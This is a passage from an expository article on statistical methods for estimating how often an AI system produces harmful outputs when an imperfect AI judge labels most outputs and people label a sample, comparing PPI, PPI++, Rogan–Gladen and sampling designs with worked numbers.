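variance = (variance of judge verdict − human label)/*m* + (variance of judge verdict)/*N*,

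where *m* is the size of the labelled sample, flags and harmful labels count as 1, and all other labels count as 0. In the example, the standard error is 0.70 points. That is slightly worse than the 0.69 from human labels alone, even though the judge is 95.7% accurate.

PPI reduces the uncertainty only a little here because so few outputs are harmful. An estimate from human labels alone is uncertain because the number of harmful outputs in the sample, here 50, varies by chance. With PPI, the uncertainty comes instead from the number of judge errors, here 43, which also varies by chance. The judge makes almost as many errors as there are harmful outputs, so most of the uncertainty remains.

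The variance per labelled output is 0.0475 for the human labels and 0.0419 for the judge's errors. The pool adds the equivalent of 0.0076 to the latter, for a PPI total of 0.0495. Even an unlimited pool would only reduce the standard error to 0.65 points.

If half of all outputs were harmful, the same judge would be slightly less accurate, at 93%, but far more useful. The sample would contain 500 harmful outputs and only about 70 judge errors, and PPI would reduce the standard error from 1.58 points to 0.97.

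### PPI++: giving the judge less weight

Plain PPI can be less precise than human labels alone because it gives the judge's verdicts full weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduce an adjustable weight, which they call power tuning. For a failure rate, the estimate is

PPI++ estimate = sample human rate + weight × (pool flag rate − sample flag rate).

With a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with a weight of 1 it is plain PPI. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the labels.

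The difference averages zero across samples, but in any particular sample it helps correct the human rate. If the judge flags 9.0% of the pool but only 8.3% of the labelled sample, the sample probably contains, by chance, a smaller share of harmful outputs than the pool. The human rate is then probably too low, and the formula raises it.

How much to raise the estimate depends on how many harmful outputs come with each extra flag. In the labelled sample, 54.2% of the outputs the judge flagged are harmful, compared with 0.5% of those it passed. Replacing a passed output with a flagged one therefore adds 0.54 harmful outputs on average. Plain PPI instead counts each extra flag as one whole harmful output, although almost half of the flags are false.

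The best weight is a little below 0.54, because the pool's flag rate is also subject to chance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic derive it by minimising the variance:

best weight = covariance of verdicts and human labels / [(1 + *m*/*N*) × variance of verdicts].

The covariance measures how much more often flags and harmful labels occur together than they would by chance. It is 0.045 − 0.05 × 0.083, or 0.0409. The variance of the verdicts is 0.083 × 0.917, or 0.0761. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.54, as before. Dividing that by 1.1, because the pool is ten times the size of the sample, gives a weight of 0.49.

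With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.53 points. The exact weight matters little, since weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give standard errors of 0.57 and 0.58 points. The evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same labels, so the failure-rate estimate is only approximately unbiased. In this example, though, uncertainty in the judge's precision would typically move the weight only between about 0.4 and 0.6.

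### Comparing the estimators

The Rogan–Gladen estimator turns out to fit the PPI++ formula too. Within the labelled sample, the estimated error rates reproduce the judge's flag rate exactly:

sample flag rate = J × sample human rate + (1 − specificity).

Using this to replace (1 − specificity) in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = sample human rate + (1/J) × (pool flag rate − sample flag rate).

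Its weight is therefore 1/J, or 1.16 in the example. When the labelled sample is a random draw from the same population as the pool, the four estimates differ only in the weight they give the judge.

| Estimator | Weight | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Estimate if the pool flag rate were 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | 0.69 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 5.0% |
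| PPI++ | 0.49 | 5.0% | 0.53 | 4.0% to 6.0% | 5.3% |
| PPI | 1 | 5.0% | 0.70 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.16 | 5.0% | 0.81 | 3.4% to 6.6% | 5.8% |

Each interval in the table is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The estimates agree at 5.0% only because the flag rate in this example is the same in the pool and the sample. The last column shows how the estimates differ when chance makes the two rates unequal.

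Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. The weights explain why. As the weight rises from zero, the variance falls to a minimum and then climbs. The best weight is always below 1, because each extra flag implies at most one extra harmful output. PPI's weight is 1, and Rogan–Gladen's is always above 1 unless the judge is perfect, so Rogan–Gladen's is further past the minimum.

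Chen, Lu and colleagues also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is optimal when the human and judge labels are both yes or no. In large samples, it reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have. Maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit all the data, also reaches this minimum. An evaluator with yes-or-no labels therefore has little reason to look for another estimator.

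That result assumes that the evaluator knows only the judge's verdict on each unlabelled output. Other information could improve the estimate. If the judge's flags are usually right for violent threats but usually wrong for financial advice, a flag on a threat should count for more. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe an extension that would use such information but leave developing it to future work.

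Rogan–Gladen's one compensating advantage is that it can stay valid when the rate of harm differs between the pool and the labelled sample.

### Simulations and real comparisons

The precision lost by using Rogan–Gladen depends heavily on the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated judges with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%, using 2,000 outputs and human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. J is only 0.2 for such a judge, so Rogan–Gladen gives the judge a weight of 5. PPI++ intervals were also typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. These judges are much weaker than the one in the worked example, where the differences are smaller.

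Chen, Lu and colleagues then tested the estimators on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and choose the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 10% of the human votes as the labelled sample. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

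In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. In another, the intervals almost always contained it, because the judge's errors happened to cancel. So good coverage in one comparison is no evidence that the same judge's labels can be used without correction in another.

All of the corrected intervals had adequate coverage, but they differed greatly in width. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average width was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals spanned most of the possible range, which made them too wide to be useful.

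The comparison omits an estimate from human labels alone, which would have done well. Each split used roughly 41 to 49 human votes, for which the standard formula gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ seems to have gained no precision from these judges and may have lost a little.

This is possible because PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human labels alone only in large samples. With few human labels, the evaluator may misjudge how much weight to give the judge's labels, and this can add more error than those labels remove. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact error, for samples of any size, of a version of PPI++ that splits the labelled sample. They found that it beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is above a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

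Correction can still help when the human-labelled sample is small. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used PPI++ to measure the quality of search results, with 30 queries labelled by humans and 60,000 by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error fell from 4.45 with the human labels alone to 3.50. In a separate test on a live search system, the judge's uncorrected scores were too high by similar amounts for three versions of the system and could not separate them. The corrected scores did rank the versions, and a later experiment with customers confirmed the order.

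#### When a correction makes a ranking worse

Correction does not always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using different judges and 100 random splits of the data. They counted how often each method reproduced the full ranking based on human votes.

| Judge | Share of human-labelled comparisons | Exact ranking, uncorrected | Exact ranking, Rogan–Gladen |
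|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already put the models in nearly the right order. Correcting each model's win rate with a small labelled sample removed bias but added enough chance variation to swap neighbouring models in the ranking. With four times as many labels, the correction helped.

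An evaluator who needs only a ranking should therefore compare the size of the bias with the noise the correction would add. If the evaluator reports the failure rate itself, the judge's errors do not partly cancel as they do in comparisons, so the uncorrected figure is hard to defend unless those errors are known to be very small. The experiment tested only Rogan–Gladen, the noisiest of the corrections, and noise might have affected a ranking based on PPI++ less.

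### Judges that give graded scores

Many judges return a score or a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. PPI and PPI++ also work for these, but PPI++ is not always optimal. It multiplies every score by the same weight, which assumes that each extra point on the judge's scale means the same increase in harm. But on a five-point scale, outputs scored 1, 2 and 3 might almost all be harmless, while most of those scored 5 are harmful.

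Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, deal with this through recalibration. The evaluator uses some of the human labels to learn what share of outputs people call harmful at each score, then replaces the judge's score with that share. For a failure rate, their estimate in its ideal form is

estimate = average recalibrated score over all outputs + average of (human label − recalibrated score) over labelled outputs.

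The second average corrects for any remaining error, as in PPI.

Suppose the judge in the worked example also labeled each flag sure or unsure. Of its 83 flags, 40 are sure, of which 38 are correct, and 43 are unsure, of which 7 are correct. The recalibrated scores are 0.95 for a sure flag, 0.16 for an unsure one and 0.005 for a pass. If the pool has the same mix, the standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.40 points.

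Most of that gain comes from the extra information, not the recalibration. Simply scoring the three verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0 and applying PPI++ would give a standard error of 0.43. Asking a judge for graded scores is therefore worthwhile even if the evaluator has too few labels to recalibrate them well.

Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with a three-level judge. As the relationship between the judge's levels and the true scores became less linear, PPI, PPI++ and the recalibrated estimates all kept their coverage, but recalibration gave the narrowest intervals.

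A flexible recalibration will match the labels it was learned from too closely. Ji and colleagues therefore split the labelled sample into three parts, learn the recalibration on one part, correct the estimate on another, and then rotate the parts. They prove that in large samples the result is more precise than human labels alone, even if the learned recalibration is wrong, provided the scores carry some information about the human labels. In the worked example, each part would contain only about 17 harmful outputs, which is enough to estimate a few averages roughly but too few to learn a detailed curve.

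## How many human labels a judge can save

With 1,000 human labels and a pool of 10,000 outputs, PPI++ reduced the standard error in the worked example from 0.69 points to 0.53. Evaluators pay for labels, so it helps to express that gain in labels too. The variance of an estimate from human labels alone halves when the number of labels doubles. Dividing that variance by the variance of the combined estimate therefore shows how many labels each human label is worth once the judge's verdicts are added. This ratio is the saving factor. For PPI++ with the best weight, it is

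saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ² / (1 + *m*/*N*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, *m* is the size of the labelled sample and *N* is the size of the pool. With an unlimited pool, this becomes 1/(1 − ρ²).

The square of the correlation, ρ², is the share of the variance in the human labels that the judge's verdicts explain. A large pool of judge-labeled items removes the uncertainty due to that share, but only more human labels can reduce the rest.

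In the example, ρ² is about 0.46, so the saving factor can't exceed 1.86. With the pool of 10,000, the factor is 1.72, so the 1,000 labels are as informative as 1,720 would be without a judge. Or the evaluator could collect about 560 labels, run the judge on the same pool and get the same precision as 1,000 labels without a judge.

PPI++ is already optimal for yes-or-no labels in large samples, so a better formula can't produce a tenfold saving from these verdicts. A tenfold saving requires a ρ² of 0.9. At a failure rate of 5%, a judge that caught every failure would reach that only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless output in 180.

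A judge that often agrees with human labels does not necessarily save any. If a judge flagged a random 5% of outputs in the example, it would agree with the human labels 90.5% of the time and report the right failure rate on average. But its correlation with the human labels would be zero, so it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on the saving in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. It applies when each of the model's outputs is either right or wrong, or either safe or unsafe. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that are right, or safe, then ρ² is at most one half and the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however large the pool.

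In a safety evaluation, a model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are harmless. The theorem therefore applies when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of harmful outputs.

The proof expresses ρ² in terms of the judge's accuracy, the gap between that accuracy and the model's score, and the share of the model's failures that the judge detects, then maximises it. If the judge detects none of the failures, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it detects all of them, ρ² is highest when the judge and the model are equally accurate, and approaches one half as both become nearly perfect. If it detects only some of them, ρ² still cannot exceed one half.

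The example's failure rate can illustrate the best case. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge catches all 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. Each flagged output is then equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so its label has a variance of 0.25. Since a tenth of all outputs are flagged, the unexplained variance is 0.025, compared with 0.0475 for the human labels. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a saving factor of 1.9.

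Dorner and colleagues also used real data to calculate the highest possible saving. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, it stayed below two for all six models. Graded scores helped somewhat. With the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the saving slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

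Judges and the models they evaluate have both become more accurate. The limit in the theorem depends on how the two accuracies compare, so progress in both does not remove it.

### When a judge errs less often than the model fails

Dorner and colleagues suggest that a judge could save more labels on tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform, and on tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Toxicity seems to fit both, since insults are often easy to recognise and large sets of labelled comments exist. But the theorem compares error rates, not difficulty, so a judge that mislabels only 2% of outputs is still subject to the limit if just 1% of the outputs are harmful.

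The judge in the worked example narrowly fails to meet the condition, because it mislabels 4.3% of outputs and the model fails on 5%. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit, which is twice the model's failure rate divided by the judge's error rate. Here the limit is 2.3, above the 1.86 that this judge can reach.

Judges can save more human labels in jailbreak tests. The figures in Gao's study of HarmBench imply that the dedicated classifier mislabelled about 10% of the responses, and that 45% of the responses were harmful. Its saving factor could be almost 3. If a defence cut the share of harmful responses to 3% and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the factor would fall to about 1.15. Judges therefore save fewer labels on well-defended systems than on systems that fail often, even though evaluators need more labels to find any harm in well-defended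 systems.

Disagreement between raters can lower the limit further. If each reference label comes from one randomly chosen person, even a judge that estimated the exact share of people who would call an output harmful could not reliably predict that person's label. The highest possible ρ² is then roughly equal to alpha, the agreement score between raters. For the large toxicity dataset with an alpha of 0.27, the saving factor would be at most about 1.4. Using a majority vote of several raters raises the limit but requires more labels per output.

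### Rogan–Gladen compared with human labels alone

Lee and colleagues ask whether an evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should use them to correct a judge or simply average them. They compare the variances of the two estimates, assuming an unlimited pool of examples for the judge to label, and define the "favourable region" as the cases where the corrected judge's estimate has the lower variance. They correct the judge with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so the comparison does not apply to PPI++.

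To meet these requirements, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even when half of all outputs are harmful. Both must be above 95.8% when 5% of outputs are harmful, and above 99.5% when 0.5% are.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none fell in the favourable region, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did fall inside the region on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. They point out that the same judge can be more accurate on an easier task.

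A judge outside the region can still save labels with PPI++. For large random samples, the Rogan–Gladen variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of human labels alone, so Rogan–Gladen beats them only if ρ² is above one half. PPI++ reaches a saving factor of two at the same point. The seven judges on Chatbot Arena could therefore have saved some labels with PPI++, though fewer than half. This also means that Rogan–Gladen can't beat human labels alone when the condition of Dorner and colleagues holds.

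### Small labelled samples and rare harm

As noted earlier, PPI++ needs a minimum correlation to beat a small sample of human labels alone. For Gaussian data (labels and scores that follow a bell curve), Mani and colleagues show that the correlation must be above

1/√(*m* − 2).

The threshold is 0.19 with 30 human labels and 0.10 with 100. It rises to 0.28 and 0.14 if the evaluator splits the labels in two, estimates the weight on each half and applies it to the other half. Splitting keeps the estimate unbiased for any kind of data. If the judge's labels are pure noise, the best weight is zero, but chance patterns in the sample will move the estimated weight away from zero. With 50 labels, this makes the variance of the split estimate about 4% higher than that of an estimate made without a judge.

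The Gaussian rule can be misleading when harmful outputs are rare. The correlation in the worked example is 0.68, so the rule implies that ten labels are enough for the split version, but 60% of samples of ten would contain no harmful outputs. Those samples give no information about how often flags and harm occur together, which determines the weight.

Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula that covers yes-or-no labels. By this formula, with the judge in the example and an unlimited pool, the split version needs about 58 labels to beat human labels alone. If only 0.5% of outputs were harmful, it would need about 480, and even 1,000 labels would be worth only about 5% more with the judge than without it.

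Plain PPI does much worse when harm is rare. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with a large pool, it beats human labels alone only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. For rare harm, this roughly means that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. The judge in the example barely meets this condition, with a precision of 54%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, its precision is 10%, and the plain PPI estimate has almost eight times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone. The evaluator's 1,000 labels would then be worth about 130 labels used without the judge.

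Small samples also make the confidence intervals unreliable. If the evaluator uses the same labels to set the weight and to measure the uncertainty, the usual formula always gives PPI++ a smaller standard error than human labels alone, even when PPI++ is less precise. When Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

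When harm is rare, the formula can fail completely. If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, 37% of samples of 200 will contain no harmful output. PPI++ then gives the judge zero weight and estimates a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. An exact interval from the human labels would correctly include failure rates up to 1.8%.

### Testing a failure limit with a noisy judge

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test uses the labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses the formula for the raw judge rate to calculate how often the judge would flag outputs if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. The system passes only if the judge's flag rate on the pool is below this figure by a safety margin. The margin accounts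 for chance variation in the pool and in both estimates, and keeps the risk of passing a system over the limit at about 5%.

The worked example shows how much the test depends on knowing the judge's errors. For each method, the table below gives the lowest limit the system would pass, to one decimal place.

| Method | Lowest limit passed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 6.3% |
| Noisy test, error rates estimated from the 1,000 labels | 6.4% |
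| PPI++ | 5.9% |
| Noisy test, error rates known exactly | 5.6% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the two versions of the noisy test the "oracle gap". They also derive when their test is more likely to pass a safe system than a test that uses human labels alone. When the failure rate is close to the limit, this requires ρ² to be above one half, as for Rogan–Gladen.

They tried the test on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. Two small language models classified the comments as toxic or not, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. A failure here meant a wrong classification, not a toxic output. The noisy test did better than human labels alone when the judge was capable or the classifier was weak. PPI methods usually did better still, especially with poor judges, but no method matched the noisy test when the judge's error rates were known.

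Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test shows evaluators what is wrong with a judge. They warn that the test's approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the labelled sample is extremely small.

### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

Approximate error rates might help too, given how valuable exact ones are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses maximum likelihood but keeps sensitivity and the false-flag rate (1 − specificity) within set bounds, so that a small labelled sample can't produce implausible values.

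If an evaluator knows both error rates exactly, the saving factor is 1 + (*N*/*m*) × ρ². This has no upper limit, because a larger pool keeps adding precision. In the worked example, the factor would be 5.6 instead of 1.72, and the standard error would fall to 0.29 points.

If the assumed sensitivity or false-flag rate is wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, nearly all of this risk comes from the false-flag rate. If the evaluator in the example assumed a false-flag rate of 3% instead of the true 4%, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.9 percentage points too high. A one-point error in sensitivity would shift it by only 0.05 points. To do better than PPI++, the evaluator would need to know the false-flag rate to within about half a point. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an error of that size is as large as the rate itself.

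In practice, evaluators rarely have such knowledge, so the method takes its bounds from the labelled sample. It uses the middle 75% of the plausible values for each error rate. In the example, the bounds would be about 83% to 93% for sensitivity and 3.4% to 4.8% for false flags. The method therefore uses the same labels to set the bounds and to estimate the failure rate. Its theory does not cover this reuse, as noted in the paper.

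The gains are correspondingly modest. On Jigsaw, again with a small toxicity classifier as the system under test, the method reduced the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, which is like having 10% more labels. A version that sets separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 23%, which is like having 30% more labels. Part of that gain comes from the extra information in the confidence scores.

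### Using a judge with few or no new labels

A judge's verdicts alone can't determine a system's failure rate. A flag rate of 8.3% could come from a perfect judge and a system that fails 8.3% of the time, or from a system that never fails and a judge that wrongly flags 8.3% of outputs. An evaluator who collects no new human labels needs to know the judge's error rates from earlier labels.

Older labels can be enough if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new system. Suppose the evaluator in the example runs the judge on 10,000 outputs from the second system, whose true failure rate is 2.5%, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction using the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated on the first system. The estimate would typically have an interval of about 1% to 4%, as precise as one from 400 new human labels. That would show that the second system fails less than 5% of the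 time, but not whether it fails less than 3% of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the second system's harmless outputs instead of 4%, the estimate would rise to 3.6%, and the error would not be visible in the verdicts.

An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can use fewer human labels. The judge's flags include all the harmful outputs it catches, so whatever its false-flag rate, the failure rate can't be higher than the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. In the example, the labelled sample puts sensitivity at 79% or more, so a flag rate of 8.3% means a failure rate of at most about 10.5%. If the requirement is to stay below 15%, no new labels are necessary, provided the judge is as good at catching the new system's harmful outputs. For a requirement of 1%, the judge would have to flag no more than 0.79% of outputs, which is not feasible for a judge that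 wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones.

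## Choosing which outputs people label

The corrections described so far assume that people label a random sample. Evaluators often have reason to choose outputs differently. In the worked example, the judge passed about 92% of the outputs in a random sample, and nearly all of those are harmless, so most of the human labels would go to harmless outputs. But choosing differently is safe only under the selection assumption listed earlier, which is that the evaluator knows and can correct for any link between an output's harmfulness and its chance of getting a human label.

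Statisticians distinguish three ways labels can be missing. Labels are "missing completely at random" when every output has the same chance of getting one. They are "missing at random" when the chance varies only with things recorded for every output. If those are the judge's verdict and the prompt's topic, for example, outputs with the same verdict and topic have the same chance of being labeled. Labels are "missing not at random" when the chance depends on harmfulness itself, even among outputs with the same recorded information.

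The sample of user complaints mentioned earlier belongs in the last group, as does a sample from which raters skipped the most disturbing items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that on the image-sharing platform Pinterest, the share of views going to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason the paper gives for not relying on reports is that some users don't report content they went looking for.

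The true failure rate in the worked example is 5%. The table below shows the rate an evaluator would report on average with each of three methods if they wrongly treated the labelled outputs as a random sample.

| Chance of getting a human label | Human labels alone | Plain PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all outputs | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Twice as high for flagged outputs | 8.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
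| Twice as high for harmful outputs | 9.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Oversampling flagged outputs adds false flags to the sample, so PPI and Rogan–Gladen both subtract too much. Rogan–Gladen is still correct in the last row because it uses only sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator calculates separately for harmful and harmless outputs. Its estimate is correct only if the labelled harmful outputs are typical of all harmful outputs. Users probably complain more about blatant abuse than about subtly bad advice, and if the judge also catches blatant abuse more often, its estimated sensitivity will be too high.

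Song and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with 46,418 observations for which they knew every housing price. They made observations 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be in the labelled sample if their price was above the 60th or 80th percentile, then estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. All six methods they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the true prices in the labelled sample. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger, and the few estimates close to the truth were close by luck. The six methods did not include Rogan–Gladen, which needs yes-or-no labels.

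Evaluators can only partly check for such problems. If the judge flags 12% of the labelled sample but 8.3% of the pool, the sample is not random. That gap could arise because harmful outputs were twice as likely to be labelled, or because flagged outputs were about one and a half times as likely to be, and the two cases need different corrections. Matching flag rates wouldn't rule out these problems either, because how harmful the unlabelled outputs are is unknown. Song and colleagues therefore advise justifying the assumption by how the sample was drawn rather than by a statistical test.

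### Labelling only the flagged outputs

A common shortcut is to have people check only the outputs the judge flags. This saves a lot of work when harm is rare, which is why *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which includes 6,642 human labels, used it.

In the worked example, people would label the 830 flagged outputs in the pool and find 450 of them harmful, a precision of 54%. Multiplying the raw judge rate of 8.3% by this precision, as Gao proposes, gives a failure rate of 4.5%. The true rate is 5%, because the pool also contains 50 harmful outputs that the judge didn't flag and nobody read.

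The evaluator can't tell from these labels how large the gap is. Suppose the judge had missed 550 harmful outputs instead of 50. Its sensitivity would halve to 45%, and the true failure rate would be 10%. But the judge would have flagged the same 830 outputs, people would have found the same 450 harmful, and the estimate would still be 4.5%. An evaluator who calculated sensitivity from the labelled outputs would get 100% in both cases, because a sample of flagged outputs contains no misses.

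The shortcut still gives a lower limit on the share of harmful outputs. At least 4.5% of the outputs are harmful, so the system has failed a requirement to stay below 3%, however many harmful outputs the judge missed. The shortcut can't show that a system has passed.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only if a cheaper test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

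*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. Among the people biopsied, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. When the biopsy results for each group are scaled up to the full group, sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, which means the scan misses almost half of the cancers.

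### Labelling some of the outputs the judge passed

The same correction works for AI judges. People label most or all of the outputs the judge flags, plus a random sample of the others drawn at a known, lower rate. The evaluator then weights each label by the inverse of that output's chance of selection (inverse-probability weighting).

Suppose people label all 830 flagged outputs and one in ten of the 9,170 unflagged ones, for a total of 1,747 labels. They would typically find 450 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and 5 among the 917 unflagged ones they label. Each of those 5 represents ten unflagged outputs, so the estimate is 450 + 50 = 500 harmful outputs, or 5% of all 10,000.

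Finding one more missed harm would raise the estimated failure rate to 5.1% and lower the estimated sensitivity from 90% to 88%. The effect is much larger when people label a smaller share of the passed outputs. If they labelled only one in 100, each harmful output they found would count as 100. About 60% of such samples would contain no missed harm, and the estimates would then be a 4.5% failure rate and 100% sensitivity. With one missed harm in the sample, they would be 5.5% and 82%.

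Cronin and Vickers warn that a corrected estimate can depend heavily on a single missed case. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test and found that one missed case would have reduced its corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%. When they simulated screening 5,000 people and verifying 10% of them, the 95% intervals for a measure of the test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

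Safety evaluations face the same difficulty, because a good judge misses few harmful outputs and so leaves few for people to find. An evaluator should report how many missed harms people found and give an exact interval for that count. In the one-in-ten design, finding 5 missed harms among 917 outputs puts the pool's failure rate between 4.7% and 5.7%.

This way of choosing outputs can also make the estimate more precise. If people label 500 flagged and 500 passed outputs from the pool, the standard error is about 0.38 points, compared with 0.53 for PPI++ and 0.69 for human labels alone, both with 1,000 random labels. Each label is then worth about 3.2 random labels used alone. The limits on savings described earlier assume random labelling, so they don't apply here. But people would typically find only two or three missed harms among the 500 passed outputs, so the evaluator would have only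 a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

### Sampling within groups

Dividing outputs by the judge's verdict is a simple form of stratified sampling. The evaluator splits the pool into groups, or strata, before people label any outputs. The evaluator then draws outputs at random within each group for people to label, and weights each group's result by its share of the pool.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine this with PPI++ by giving the judge a separate weight in each group, such as one for violent threats and another for financial advice. They prove that in large samples the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from ordinary PPI++, even if each group gets labels in proportion to its size. The gain is largest when the judge's accuracy differs between groups.

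A simpler method may give most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, labelled the same share of each group and took a weighted average of the human labels. They tested this on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, for which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Adding even the best possible linear correction, which nobody could know in advance, reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

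The correction adds little because the grouping has already used most of the information in the scores. In the worked example, it would add nothing because the groups are "flagged" and "passed". Every output in a group has the same verdict, so the verdicts in the sample can't differ from those in the rest of the group, and PPI++ has no difference to correct.

Dividing outputs into many small groups works poorly when labels are scarce. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, using 40 groups left 30 of them with only two labels each, and using 20 groups gave a lower error. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend at least 50 labels per group for the usual confidence intervals.

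Giving some groups more than their share of labels is riskier. In theory, the extra labels should go to the groups where human labels vary most, but the evaluator doesn't know which groups those are before collecting the labels. Liu and colleagues estimated the variation from the judge's probabilities. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

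The worst result came from answers that the judge rated as almost certainly well supported. People agreed with the judge on only 77% of them, but the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five because the judge's confidence was so high. The equivalent in a safety evaluation would be a group of outputs that the judge passes with high confidence but that contains much of the missed harm. When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme to imitate overconfidence, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests.

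### Sampling where the judge is unsure

Active sampling goes further and gives each output its own chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that the best chance is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error on that output. As this is unknown, for yes-or-no labels they use the judge's uncertainty, which is highest when the judge puts the probability of harm at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. Their estimate is

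estimate = average over all outputs of [judge's verdict + (human label − judge's verdict) / chance of selection],

where the second term is zero for outputs without a human label. If an output has a one-in-ten chance of selection, people label it one time in ten and its error then counts ten times, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is. In the best case in their experiments, active sampling saved over 80% of the labels that an estimate without a model would have needed.

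The danger is again an overconfident judge. Suppose the judge passes a harmful output so confidently that the output has only a one in 1,000 chance of being selected for labeling. If people do label it, its label adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate for a pool of 10,000 outputs. Zrnic and Candès limit this effect by mixing the active rule with uniform sampling. With a budget of 1,000 labels and an equal mix, every output has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no label can add more than 0.2 percentage points.

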